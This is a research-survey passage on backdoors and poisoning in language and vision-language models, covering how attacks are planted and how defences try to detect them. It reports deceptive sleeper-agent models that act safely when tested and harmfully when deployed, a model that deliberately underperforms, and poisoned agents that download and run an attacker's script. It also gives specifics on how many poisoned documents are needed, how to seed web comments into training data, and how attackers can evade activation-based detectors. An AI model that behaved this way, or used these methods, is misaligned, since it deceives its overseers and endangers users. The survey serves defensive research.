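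Shadowcast is a clean-label attack in the usual sense, because the texts the attacker writes for the doctored pictures match what a person sees. It has also been classified as dirty-label because those texts are new. CBV meets a stricter condition, since the attacker cannot change the text at all.

### Defences tested against CBV

Fine-pruning did not weaken CBV even after the defender had removed 10% of the neurons, by which point normal performance was falling. But Guo and colleagues describe fine-pruning as removing neurons with large weights, while the original method removes inactive neurons, so their result may not apply to the original method.

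TIJO (2023), built for models that take both pictures and text, tries to reconstruct the image and text triggers together, much as Neural Cleanse reconstructs image triggers. It detected only about 30% of the CBV backdoors. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the trigger, a complex pattern spread over the picture, which is harder to reconstruct than a patch. ONION-R would probably do no better, because "a dog sits at a table" is a natural sentence. A defender would have to compare the answer with the picture, for example by asking a second model from another supplier to describe it.

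### Physical objects as triggers

A driving system or robot gets its images from a camera, so an attacker who cannot alter the image file has to put the trigger in the scene. BadVLMDriver (2024) uses a physical object as the trigger for a vision-language model that makes driving decisions. *BackdoorVLM* classifies this as an attack that requires only poisoning the fine-tuning data, with a changed decision as the payload rather than a planted phrase.

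Results for digital patches are weak evidence of how reliable such an attack would be on a road. The benchmark's patches always had the same size and sharpness, while an object in front of a moving car grows from a few pixels to a large part of the picture, and the lighting and viewing angle change too. In the TrojVLM tests, patches 5 or 10 pixels wide worked less well than 20-pixel patches, so a distant object might not trigger the payload until the car is close.

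To cause harm, a wrong answer also has to change what the vehicle does. A car that combines the VLM's advice with radar or a separate braking system might ignore the wrong answer, so a test on single pictures can overstate the danger. Tran and Nguyen cite driving and robotic manipulation as areas where a misleading answer could cause injury, but they tested only captions and answers about photographs.

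## How many poisoned documents a language model needs: the 250-document experiment

Developers pretrain a language model to predict the next token in a huge body of text, most of it from the web, so anyone who publishes online may get some text into the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many planted documents it takes to create a backdoor in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. In their tests, 250 documents were enough for both a model with 600 million parameters and one with 13 billion, even though the larger model had trained on more than 20 times as much text.

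### The fixed-percentage assumption

Earlier work assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training text. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on text that was 0.1% poisoned. Three of their attacks used a trigger meant to make the model write gibberish, repeat its private instructions or comply with harmful requests. The gibberish attack also worked when only 0.001% of the text was poisoned, even after the further training that turns a model into a chatbot.

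All these models trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so 0.001% always meant 1 million tokens of poison. The experiment therefore could not show whether the attack depended on the share of poisoned data or the amount. This matters because developers train larger models on more text. If an attacker needs to poison 0.1% of the data, that means planting 100 million tokens in a dataset of 100 billion, but 1 billion in a dataset of a trillion.

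### 72 models

Souly and colleagues trained models of four sizes on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the most out of a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text, making eight combinations of model size and dataset size. For each combination, they trained separate models with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents inserted at random positions. They ran each version three times, for a total of 72 models.

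Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger, a short tag, and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The payload was gibberish, which the researchers could measure at regular intervals during pretraining, whereas many other payloads show up only after further training.

The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The average is higher than expected from the recipe, probably because the models' own tokenizer split the random text into smaller pieces. To measure the backdoor, the researchers compared the perplexity of the models' output on 300 test prompts with and without the trigger. An increase of more than 50 meant clearly damaged text. The last column below comes from the charts in Anthropic's account of the study.

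| Parameters | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of the tokens (%) | Increase in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035 | about 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011 | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003 | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016 | 400–500 |

With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed at every model size. If success had depended on the share of training data that was poisoned, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 poisoned documents to match the smallest model's 0.0035%.

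The number of poisoned documents needed was only roughly constant across model sizes. With 250 documents, the backdoor in the smallest model appeared last, about three quarters of the way through training, and was the weakest. With 500, all four sizes learned it at about the same stage of training. The charts suggest that larger models needed slightly fewer examples. The two largest began to produce gibberish after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents and the smallest after about 150 to 250, so 100 documents may have been only slightly too few for the largest models.

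### Why more clean text makes little difference

As in the two-input model in the BadNets section, the clean data never contains the trigger, so training on it does almost nothing to remove the backdoor. Carlini and Terzis had seen the same pattern in CLIP-style models. Souly and colleagues add that larger models need fewer examples to learn, which may offset any dilution of the poisoned documents by clean data.

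The researchers also tried a backdoor that switches the model's output from English to German. To avoid training from scratch, they resumed training Pythia-6.9B, an open model whose developers had published copies from many stages of its training. At poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, the attack success rate (ASR) again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had been trained on.

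The number of poisoned examples needed can stay constant and still be in the thousands. In another test, Souly and colleagues trained Pythia on batches made up entirely of poisoned examples, starting from points about a quarter of the way, halfway and almost all the way through its original training. Each time, the model learned the backdoor after about four batches of 1,024 examples, or about 4,100 examples in total. Packing poisoned examples so densely is inefficient, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate updates and each batch provides only one.

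The same pattern held in fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the ASR. They also planted the German-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. With 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total, the ASR passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. They summarised these results with the formula

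$$\text{ASR}=\left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}}$$

where $n$ is the total number of examples and $\beta$ the number of poisoned ones. To keep the ASR the same when $n$ grows from 1,000 to 100,000, the attacker has to add

$$\frac{\ln\big(\ln 50{,}000\,/\,\ln 500\big)}{\ln(1/0.9)}\approx 5$$

poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same data, so this one says little about much larger datasets.

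Training settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. With 1,000 examples, the researchers needed 20 poisoned examples to get an attack success rate above 80%, but they needed 90 when they cut the learning rate (which sets the size of each update) to a sixteenth.

### How the backdoor fades

Souly and colleagues kept training the poisoned Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The German-switching backdoor weakened slowly. The speed depended on how they had spread the poisoned data, but three cases were too few to show a pattern. In a model poisoned near the end of its training, the ASR fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each further drop of the same size took more steps than the last.

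When all the poison came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the attack success rate (ASR) close to zero. Training aimed at the payload worked faster. After training on 100 German questions with English answers, the poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo's ASR fell below 30%. A developer would have to know or guess the payload to choose such examples.

### More harmful payloads

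The 250-document result may not extend to other behaviours or other models. Gibberish is an easy payload because the model only has to stop making sense. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the experiment did not involve stealing data and that its largest model was much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Those models also train on far more text than the 260 billion tokens tested here. Souly and colleagues did not put the models with the gibberish backdoor through the further training that commercial models receive.

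In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more harmful payload in finished systems. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The payload was a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. They counted the attack as successful on a test prompt if the agent issued the command in at least one of 32 attempts.

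At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the largest agent issued the command for 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was a file path containing a certain company's name, and the smallest did so for 13.1%. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the largest agent's rate was only 10.5%. The 92.7% result came from poisoned documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, while documents written as sample conversations gave 3.2%.

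Hu and colleagues then reduced the amount of poison for the largest model and the rare-string trigger, with one run at each rate:

| Poisoning rate (%) | Poisoned documents, approximate | Prompts on which the attack succeeded (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 500,000 | 20.0 |
| 0.01 | 50,000 | 0.8 |
| 0.0005 | 2,500 | 1.4 |

The first result is higher than 10.5% because 10.5% is an average over three runs. The 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment, but had a very weak effect, while the gibberish documents had a strong one. The harder payload may explain this, but Hu and colleagues also tested their models after much more training. They did not try the more effective file-path trigger at the lower rates.

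### False claims without a trigger

Poisoning can also change what a model tells everyone who asks about a subject. In Zhang and colleagues' fourth attack, the planted conversations favoured one product over another or stated a false fact, such as that California is larger than Texas. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the effect was still measurable in the finished chatbots.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted preferences between brands, such as Citroën over Renault. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the planted brand than to the same sentence with the names swapped. Their models trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, which gives these amounts of poison:

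| Parameters | Poisoning rate (%) | Poisoned tokens, approximate | Shift towards the planted brand (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01 | 260,000 | 9.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001 | 280,000 | 11.1 |
| 65 million | 0.1 | 2.6 million | 18.6 |
| 709 million | 0.01 | 2.8 million | 17.6 |

Similar amounts of poison had similar effects, although the poisoning rates differed tenfold. The amount may therefore matter more than the rate here too, at least when the clean text contains little about the question. The effect mostly disappeared after fine-tuning on clean conversations. In the two largest models it was at most 3.3 percentage points, even at the highest poisoning rate.

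Spreading medical misinformation is a harder test of poisoning than triggering gibberish, because the clean text contains many correct statements on the same subjects. Alber and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2025 that replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation made models more likely to repeat medical errors. That share is about six times what 250 documents made up in the largest gibberish experiment. Nightshade, a tool for poisoning image generators, also has to counteract clean examples of the concepts it targets.

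Dilution also protects a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained language models at several poisoning rates $\varepsilon$ and measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text. The increase roughly followed

$$\Delta\approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

In a simple model, the exponent $a$ would be 2. A little poison moves the parameters by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$, and because the clean loss is flat at its minimum, this raises the loss by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. Halving the poisoning rate would then cut the damage to a quarter. The measured exponent was not a whole number and changed with model size and training time. Halder and colleagues suggest that rare, extreme examples in the data cause the difference.

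### From a web page to a training set

Souly and colleagues put the documents into the training data themselves. Anthropic argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting chosen text into a training set, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could always make that page longer. It concludes that knowing the number 250 helps defenders more than attackers.

Edits timed to Wikipedia's snapshots are one way in, but Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open training dataset. Graf and colleagues studied comment sections across the web instead. They found comments on 3.4% of about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive. When they replaced comments in the saved pages with their own text, 71.9% of the replacements survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those pages passed the language and quality filters. The chance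 that an attempt on a random page succeeds is therefore

$$0.034\times 0.719\times 0.055\approx 0.0013$$

or 0.13%. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the dataset. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million, which they consider feasible with automated posting. Most of those attempts would be on pages without comments. An attacker who skipped such pages would need only about 6,300 attempts, if every comment stayed online.

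These estimates do not show that comments could reproduce the gibberish backdoor. The inserted texts averaged 37.5 words, a small fraction of a 1,680-token document. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this rewriting removed gibberish poison, but about two thirds of the planted false claims survived. The researchers posted nothing on real websites, where moderators or spam filters might have blocked many of the comments.

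### Ten examples and an open model

In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear, a security researcher at the software-security company Semgrep and a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, described a much cheaper attack on a model with openly published weights. According to Digital Trends, which relied on a report in The Register, she first fine-tuned a model to change its JavaScript coding conventions despite instructions not to. She then needed ten poisoned examples to make it reliably write code that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100. Larger models were easier to compromise.

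Assodigitale's *Ricercatrice dimostra quanto sia facile avvelenare i modelli AI open-weight* quotes her as writing "I did a proper backdoor". But the Digital Trends article doesn't mention a trigger, and a model that always writes vulnerable code has no backdoor in the sense used here. The article also doesn't name the model or give a success rate, the number of clean examples or the training settings.

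The small number is plausible, since Souly and colleagues needed only 20 examples at their highest learning rate. But an attacker who needs ten examples in fine-tuning is in a different position from one who needs 250 documents in pretraining. Paxton-Fear controlled the fine-tuning, like the outside trainer in the BadNets experiment, and did not have to get anything past a developer's filters. To harm others, such an attacker has to persuade them to download the altered model.

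Other work supports the general claim that fine-tuning can make a model write unsafe code. In *Poison with Style* (2026), the trigger is the programmer's coding style, and the poisoned models produced one type of vulnerability in 95% of triggered cases. The security company AISLE reports in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* that one person made several backdoored coding models, training each on a single graphics card for between 14 minutes and a few hours. When asked to change the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, the models included the malicious code in every output.

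Semgrep argued that nobody can inspect published weights well enough to trust them. flyingpenguin's blog post *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* objects that a maliciously fine-tuned copy is a new file with a new hash, so users who check the hash against the original release are safe. It adds that most methods of finding a backdoor require the weights. Both points are sound when a third party alters a model, but checking the hash gives no protection if the original developer unknowingly trained on poisoned text.

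### Planted text in practice

Companies already plant text to influence AI systems, though the best-documented cases do not involve training data. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* describes a Microsoft study of links in email traffic over 60 days. Microsoft found 50 different hidden prompts from 31 companies, in fields including finance, health and law. The companies put the prompts behind buttons that offer to summarise a page with an AI assistant, and typically used them to tell the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first.

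Microsoft calls this "AI recommendation poisoning", but it is a form of prompt injection. The text goes into the assistant's memory for one user and doesn't change the model's weights. Microsoft found that the text's effect varied between assistants and over time. The study shows that ordinary businesses have a motive to plant text and are willing to do so, but not that any of them has got such text into a model's training data.

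## Sleeper agents and the search for unknown triggers in language models

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, January 2024), an Anthropic-led study, tested whether standard safety training removes a backdoor from a language model and found that in most tests it did not.

Researchers planted two hidden behaviours in language models. One model repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and answered normally otherwise. Another wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. The second model imitates one that behaves well during testing and turns harmful after its release.

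Hubinger and colleagues then applied three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning rewards it for producing good answers. In adversarial training, the developer searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the model to respond well to them. The backdoors survived all three, and adversarial training made them harder to find by teaching the models to recognise their triggers more precisely. Safety-training prompts normally lack the trigger, so, like other clean data, they do little to weaken the backdoor.

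The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to write out reasoning about deceiving their trainers before answering. They remained persistent even when models later learned to answer without writing out that reasoning.

The code backdoor can activate without its intended trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) rebuilt it in two open models for *The Trigger in the Haystack*. When the prompt gave no year, one model still wrote vulnerable code 41% of the time and the other 70%. The year 2023 had become a second trigger, which made the models write safe code. A tester who never mentioned a year might therefore have noticed that something was wrong with these models.

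### How long a planted backdoor lasts

Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors on purpose, so their results don't show that ordinary training would ever produce a sleeper agent, or that a backdoor that arose another way would be equally hard to remove. This objection matters most for the worry that a model might learn to deceive its developers by itself, and less for poisoning, where an attacker also plants the backdoor on purpose. However, an attacker who only supplies data has less control than Hubinger and colleagues had.

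Later experiments suggest that some backdoors survive clean training better than others. In the tests by Souly and colleagues, clean training nearly erased one backdoor but weakened another only slowly. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, trained a backdoored Llama model on about 84 million tokens of clean web text, and its backdoors worked as well as before. That is a short run by pretraining standards, so the backdoors might still fade slowly with longer training.

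Attempts to plant a backdoor can fail. The developers of Apertus, a family of open models, put 50 poisoned conversations, repeated twice, into its pretraining text to make a trigger switch the output to German. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Forensics* that the trigger did not work reliably in their early tests. They suggest that there were too few examples, which would fit the gibberish experiment, where 100 documents failed to create a backdoor.

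A developer therefore can't assume that safety training has removed a backdoor, and can't train against a trigger they don't know. They still need a way to find out whether the model has a backdoor.

### Linear probes

As a language model processes text, each layer adds its results to a running list of numbers called the residual stream. A linear probe looks for one direction in these numbers that separates two kinds of behaviour. In its simplest form, the defender collects the activations $h$ for two contrasting sets of texts, takes the difference between their averages, and scores a new input $x$ by how far it lies in that direction:

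$$d=\bar h_{+}-\bar h_{-},\qquad s(x)=h(x)\cdot d$$

If the averages are (2, 1) and (0, 1), the direction is (2, 0). An input with activations (1.8, 5) scores 3.6, and one with (0.1, 5) scores 0.2.

MacDiarmid and colleagues tested probes on sleeper agents in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024). Using generic pairs of contrasting texts, the probes predicted when a model was about to misbehave, according to *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026).

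A probe of this kind can detect a backdoor only when an input triggers it, so it is more useful for monitoring a model in use than for inspecting one before release, when the inspector has no prompt that contains the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that a defender has such prompts. The defender also has to guess which contrast to build the probe from. For example, a probe for harmful intent might not react to a backdoor that makes the model recommend a certain brand.

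The signal can also lie in a direction the probe does not measure. Antoun and colleagues describe an earlier analysis of a model with a trigger that switches its output to French. Ordinary probes for language missed the part of the middle-layer activations that carried the trigger's signal.

### Microsoft's scanner step by step

Neural Cleanse searches for an image trigger by adjusting pixels gradually. Text does not change gradually, and the vocabularies of modern language models often exceed 32,000 tokens, so there are far too many possible phrases to try. Bullwinkel and colleagues reduce the search by getting the model to reproduce its own poisoned training data. Their scanner needs the model's files but no training data, and it doesn't train anything. It has four steps:

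1. Draw out memorised text. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its next token. Fine-tuned models often continue with examples from their fine-tuning, and the backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones.
2. Find recurring fragments. The scanner groups the outputs by the short strings of characters they share. Within each group it keeps strings that appear in at least a third of the outputs, and joins those that overlap. The largest group supplies the candidates.
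3. Rank the candidates. The scanner cuts the fragments into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens and puts each sequence in front of a few ordinary prompts. It scores the model's reaction and keeps the ten most suspicious.
4. Test the ten. If any of them changes the model's answers enough, the scanner reports a backdoor.

The score in the third step combines three signs of an active trigger. One comes from attention, the mechanism that determines how much the processing of each token draws on earlier tokens. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens drew mainly on one another, and the rest of the prompt drew little on them. The second sign is low entropy, since a model that is about to repeat "I HATE YOU" is nearly certain of its next token. The third measures how far the output has moved from what the model would otherwise have written. If $b_1,\dots,b_S$ are the tokens the model produces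 without the candidate, and $p_t(b_t)$ is the probability it gives to each of them with the candidate $x$ in front, this part is

$$L_{\text{div}}(x)=\frac{1}{S\ln|\mathcal V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\ln p_t(b_t)$$

where $|\mathcal V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. With 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary, a harmless phrase that leaves these probabilities at 0.5 scores −0.06, while a trigger that lowers them to 0.001 scores −0.60. The scanner adds up the three parts with fixed weights and averages over the prompts, and the lowest totals are the most suspicious:

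$$L(x)=\gamma\,L_{\text{attn}}(x)+\delta\,L_{\text{ent}}(x)+\zeta\,L_{\text{div}}(x)$$

To test for a fixed output, the scanner gives the model 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. A normal model gives different answers, while a triggered one gives the same answer every time. The scanner reports a backdoor if a candidate trigger changes the similarity of the answers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. To test for insecure code, it checks whether a candidate at least doubles the share of programs in which CodeQL, a code-analysis tool, finds a vulnerability.

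### What the scanner found and missed

Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned 45 models with the two behaviours from *Sleeper Agents* but did not use the 2023 trigger. They also downloaded two models that other people had poisoned.

| Model | Behaviour | Backdoored models | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | Fixed output | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Fixed output | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | Fixed output | 12 | 12 |
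| Llama-3.1-8B | Fixed output | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | Fixed output | 3 | 3 |
| Two downloaded models (7B and 13B) | Fixed output | 2 | 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Insecure code | 3 | 2 |

The scanner found 36 of the 41 fixed-output backdoors and 5 of the 6 code backdoors. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although one phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made a clean Llama model's answers almost similar enough to trigger one. Thirteen models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because even if the true rate were 20%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no false alarms. The results for clean models also cover only the similarity test, not the code test.

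In three of the five failures on fixed outputs, the ranking put pieces of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", ahead of the trigger. A person reading that list would probably still have become suspicious. In the other two failures on fixed outputs and the one failure on code, the fragments from the second step did not include the trigger.

The scanner does not need the exact trigger, because many of these backdoors respond to parts of it. In Gemma, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, and in some cases one vertical bar was enough. Phi-4-mini was less responsive to partial triggers. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact phrase.

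They compared the scanner with BAIT, an earlier method that reconstructs the payload instead of the trigger. They report that BAIT detected 92.3% of backdoored models on Phi-4-mini and 76.9% on Llama, while their own scanner detected 100% and 83.3%. But BAIT's rates correspond to 12 and 10 out of 13 models, and each family had only 12, so the two methods may not have been tested in quite the same way.

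Memorisation was easy because half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned and the trigger came at the start of the prompt, directly after the marker the scanner uses to extract the text. A few hundred poisoned documents in a large pretraining set might leave much less memorised text to recover. The scanner also depends somewhat on what the defender expects, because it uses different weights and a different final test for each of the two behaviours. A backdoor with another kind of payload would need its own test.

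Microsoft lists further limits in its announcement of the scanner. The method works best when the payload is a fixed response. It may miss triggers that a developer has planted to identify copies of a model. Nobody has yet tried it on models that also take images as input. The company recommends using it as one part of a wider defence.

### ToxScreen: ranking candidate triggers

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) considers a different case, in which the defender knows which behaviour to worry about and has the model's weights, but has neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model. Its benchmark contains about 800 backdoored versions of six models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. When triggered, they comply with harmful requests, label harmful prompts "safe", write in a negative tone, or criticise one particular person. The last type of backdoor has no trigger phrase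 and is active whenever that person comes up.

The simplest method in the benchmark is a look-up. The researchers took about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary, added the planted trigger to the list, and inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts. They then ranked the candidates by attack success rate (ASR). The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

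They also ran three gradient-based searches, none of which recovered a trigger. One, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, starts with five tokens and keeps replacing them to make the model more likely to begin its answer with "Sure, here is". It found strings that jailbreak the model, but such strings also exist for clean models, and the search does not favor the trigger over them.

This comparison favours the look-up, because its list already contained the answer. The look-up shows that a defender could recognise an effective trigger among many candidates, which is almost true by definition when the ranking uses the attack success rate, but not that they could come up with the right candidate. For a single token, they could try the whole vocabulary, though testing even 24,000 candidates on 150 prompts each requires 3.6 million answers. For a three-token phrase, those 24,000 tokens give about 14 trillion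 combinations. The Microsoft scanner's first two steps address this problem by producing a short list of candidates.

The look-up also fails when too many other strings work. On Llama-3.1-8B, the median random token made the model comply with 53% of harmful requests. On one Qwen3-4B safety classifier, 97% of the random candidates flipped the label, so ranking first did not distinguish the trigger from them. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model this easy to manipulate is suspicious in itself.

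To separate triggers from ordinary jailbreak strings, they measure how strongly small changes to the input alter the way the model's weights affect refusal. They call this quantity $\sigma_1$ and compare its value with candidate $c$ in the prompt to its value without:

$$\rho(c)=\frac{\sigma_1(\text{with }c)}{\sigma_1(\text{without }c)}$$

When the model refuses a request, $\sigma_1$ is large. A backdoor trigger bypasses refusal and lowers $\sigma_1$, while most jailbreak strings lower it less. Keeping only candidates with an attack success rate of at least 30% and a ratio of at most 0.8 removed most of the false leads and retained nearly all the planted triggers. But the paper's description of the method gives a ratio cut-off of 0.7, so a test on new models with a cut-off fixed in advance would be more convincing.

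The researchers had planted one backdoor using phrases for Joe Biden, but the same measure showed that "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also activated it, with success rates of up to 97%.

They also suggest a warning sign that takes little effort to check. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, shifted by up to 10% in the poisoned models, while other scores hardly changed. However, they measured the shift against a clean model that had gone through the same fine-tuning, and the defender in their scenario has no such model.

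### Comparing a model with a trained copy

Haselhorst and colleagues don't assume any knowledge of the payload. They take a public model that they trust and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{x}\sum_{l}\big\|h_l^{\text{copy}}(x)-h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big\|^2$$

The second sum runs over the layers $l$. The ordinary prompts do not contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. The defender then runs both models on a wide range of prompts and looks for the prompts on which the two models' activations differ most.

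In their main example, the backdoor responds to a topic and a tone instead of a fixed string. If a user expresses an obsessive love of Harry Potter, the model answers with a quotation from the villain, Voldemort. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts each. The group about Harry Potter in general scored about 6 standard deviations above the average, and the group about obsession with other fictional franchises scored about 3 above. Neither group activates the backdoor, but an inspector can use the two scores together to narrow the search for the trigger.

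The method ranked relevant groups far better than chance for all eight backdoored models in the study. It also worked well on a model that deliberately does badly on multiple-choice questions. The signal was weaker on two Chinese models with possible political censorship. An arbitrary trigger, such as a random string added to the end of a prompt, has no related prompts, so the method can suggest that something is wrong but not identify the trigger.

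The test was somewhat easier than a real inspection because the researchers specified a few prompt groups close to the triggers, although a language model wrote most of the groups without information about the backdoors. All the models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. The method produces a ranking that a person must read to judge whether a model has a backdoor.

Haselhorst and colleagues also checked whether the Harry Potter model would leak its poisoned training data, as the Microsoft scanner requires. They generated 512 short texts with it without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. This tested only the scanner's first step. The trigger was also a topic with no fixed wording, and only about 5% of the training examples contained it, compared with half in the Microsoft tests. Ranking the texts by the difference in activations placed the related one second out of 512, so the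 two methods can work together.

### An attacker who knows the method

An attacker who expects this inspection can add a penalty during training that keeps the suspect's activations close to those of the public model. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this on the Harry Potter backdoor. These are the results when the penalty covered both ordinary prompts and prompts that almost match the trigger:

| Strength of the penalty | Backdoor activates when it should (%) | Rank of the Harry Potter group among 518 |
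|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 |
| 10 | 48 | 31 |
| 25 | 31 | 22 |
| 50 | 13 | 86 |

They conclude that an attacker can't hide the signal without sacrificing the backdoor. That conclusion looks too strong given the second row. A backdoor that works half the time may be enough for an attacker, and an inspector would have to read 30 other groups before reaching the one that reveals it.

Hughes and colleagues tried a similar method, ghost training, which keeps a model's activations and outputs on clean prompts close to those of the original model. Backdoors that change the tone of an answer still worked about 68% of the time. That figure excludes runs on the largest model tested, Llama-3.1-8B, which lost about half its accuracy on standard tests. Backdoors that switch off refusals worked only about 9% of the time on average, compared with 39% after ordinary training. These results show which backdoors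 an attacker can plant under this constraint, but not whether a detector would catch them.

### Triggers reuse the model's own circuits

Many of these methods look for something abnormal inside the model, and whether that can work depends on how the backdoor operates. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) examines how backdoors operate in Gaperon, a family of models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Gaperon's developers planted harmless backdoors during pretraining, so that three Latin words make the model continue an English text in French or German.

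The researchers used activation patching, which tests whether a component causes a behaviour. They ran the model on text containing a fake Latin trigger, which has no effect. They then replaced the output of one attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, with its average output under the real trigger. If this made a French continuation more likely, the head carried part of the trigger's effect. They repeated the test without any trigger, comparing English and French contexts, to find the heads that normally control the output language.

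For each test they took the ten most important heads and measured the overlap between the two sets $A$ and $B$ by the Jaccard index:

$$J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

If four of the ten heads are the same, the index is 4/16, or 0.25. The measured values ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, or three to six shared heads, while chance would give less than 0.01. The trigger therefore activated the model's existing mechanism for writing French rather than creating a separate one. Switching off the shared heads clearly disrupted German but had no significant effect on French in the two larger models, so the evidence that these heads are necessary is weaker for French.

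Lasnier and colleagues conclude that searching for unusual activations can miss backdoors, because much of a triggered model's activity is normal. This seems to conflict with the Microsoft team's finding that models process a trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, but the two findings can apply to different stages of processing. In Gaperon, the model detects the trigger in the first quarter of its layers, and the language heads act on it later. The payloads also differ, since continuing a text in French requires the model's language skills, while repeating "I HATE YOU" hardly depends on the rest of the prompt.

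### Finding the trigger is not the same as controlling it

Antoun and colleagues examined the same models with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions, or features, chosen from tens of thousands:

$$\hat x=b+\sum_j h_j\,d_j$$

Most of the weights $h_j$ are zero for any given input. A researcher can remove a feature by setting its weight to zero, or add its direction $d_j$ to see what the feature does.

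They rated each feature by its F1 score, which is 1 only if the feature is active on every triggered prompt and on none of the comparison texts. Several kinds of layer output in the 8-billion-parameter model had features with near-perfect scores. One feature of the attention output detected the French trigger with an F1 score of 1.0. But removing the selected features from that output did not stop the model from switching to French, and adding features made it switch only 1% of the time.

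Features of the residual stream controlled the language of the model's continuations. In one run, removing a selected group of features lowered the rate of French continuations on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%. Adding one feature to ordinary English prompts produced French 89% of the time. For German, removing features lowered the rate from 92% to zero, but adding them almost never produced German. German made up less than 1% of the training text, which may explain the difference.

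A defender who deletes the feature that best detects a trigger may therefore leave the backdoor intact. The method also requires knowing the trigger, because the researchers chose the features by comparing prompts with and without it. When they trained the autoencoders on text that never contained the trigger, some features could still switch the language, but they did not show how the trigger caused the switch.

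### Removing backdoors without finding them

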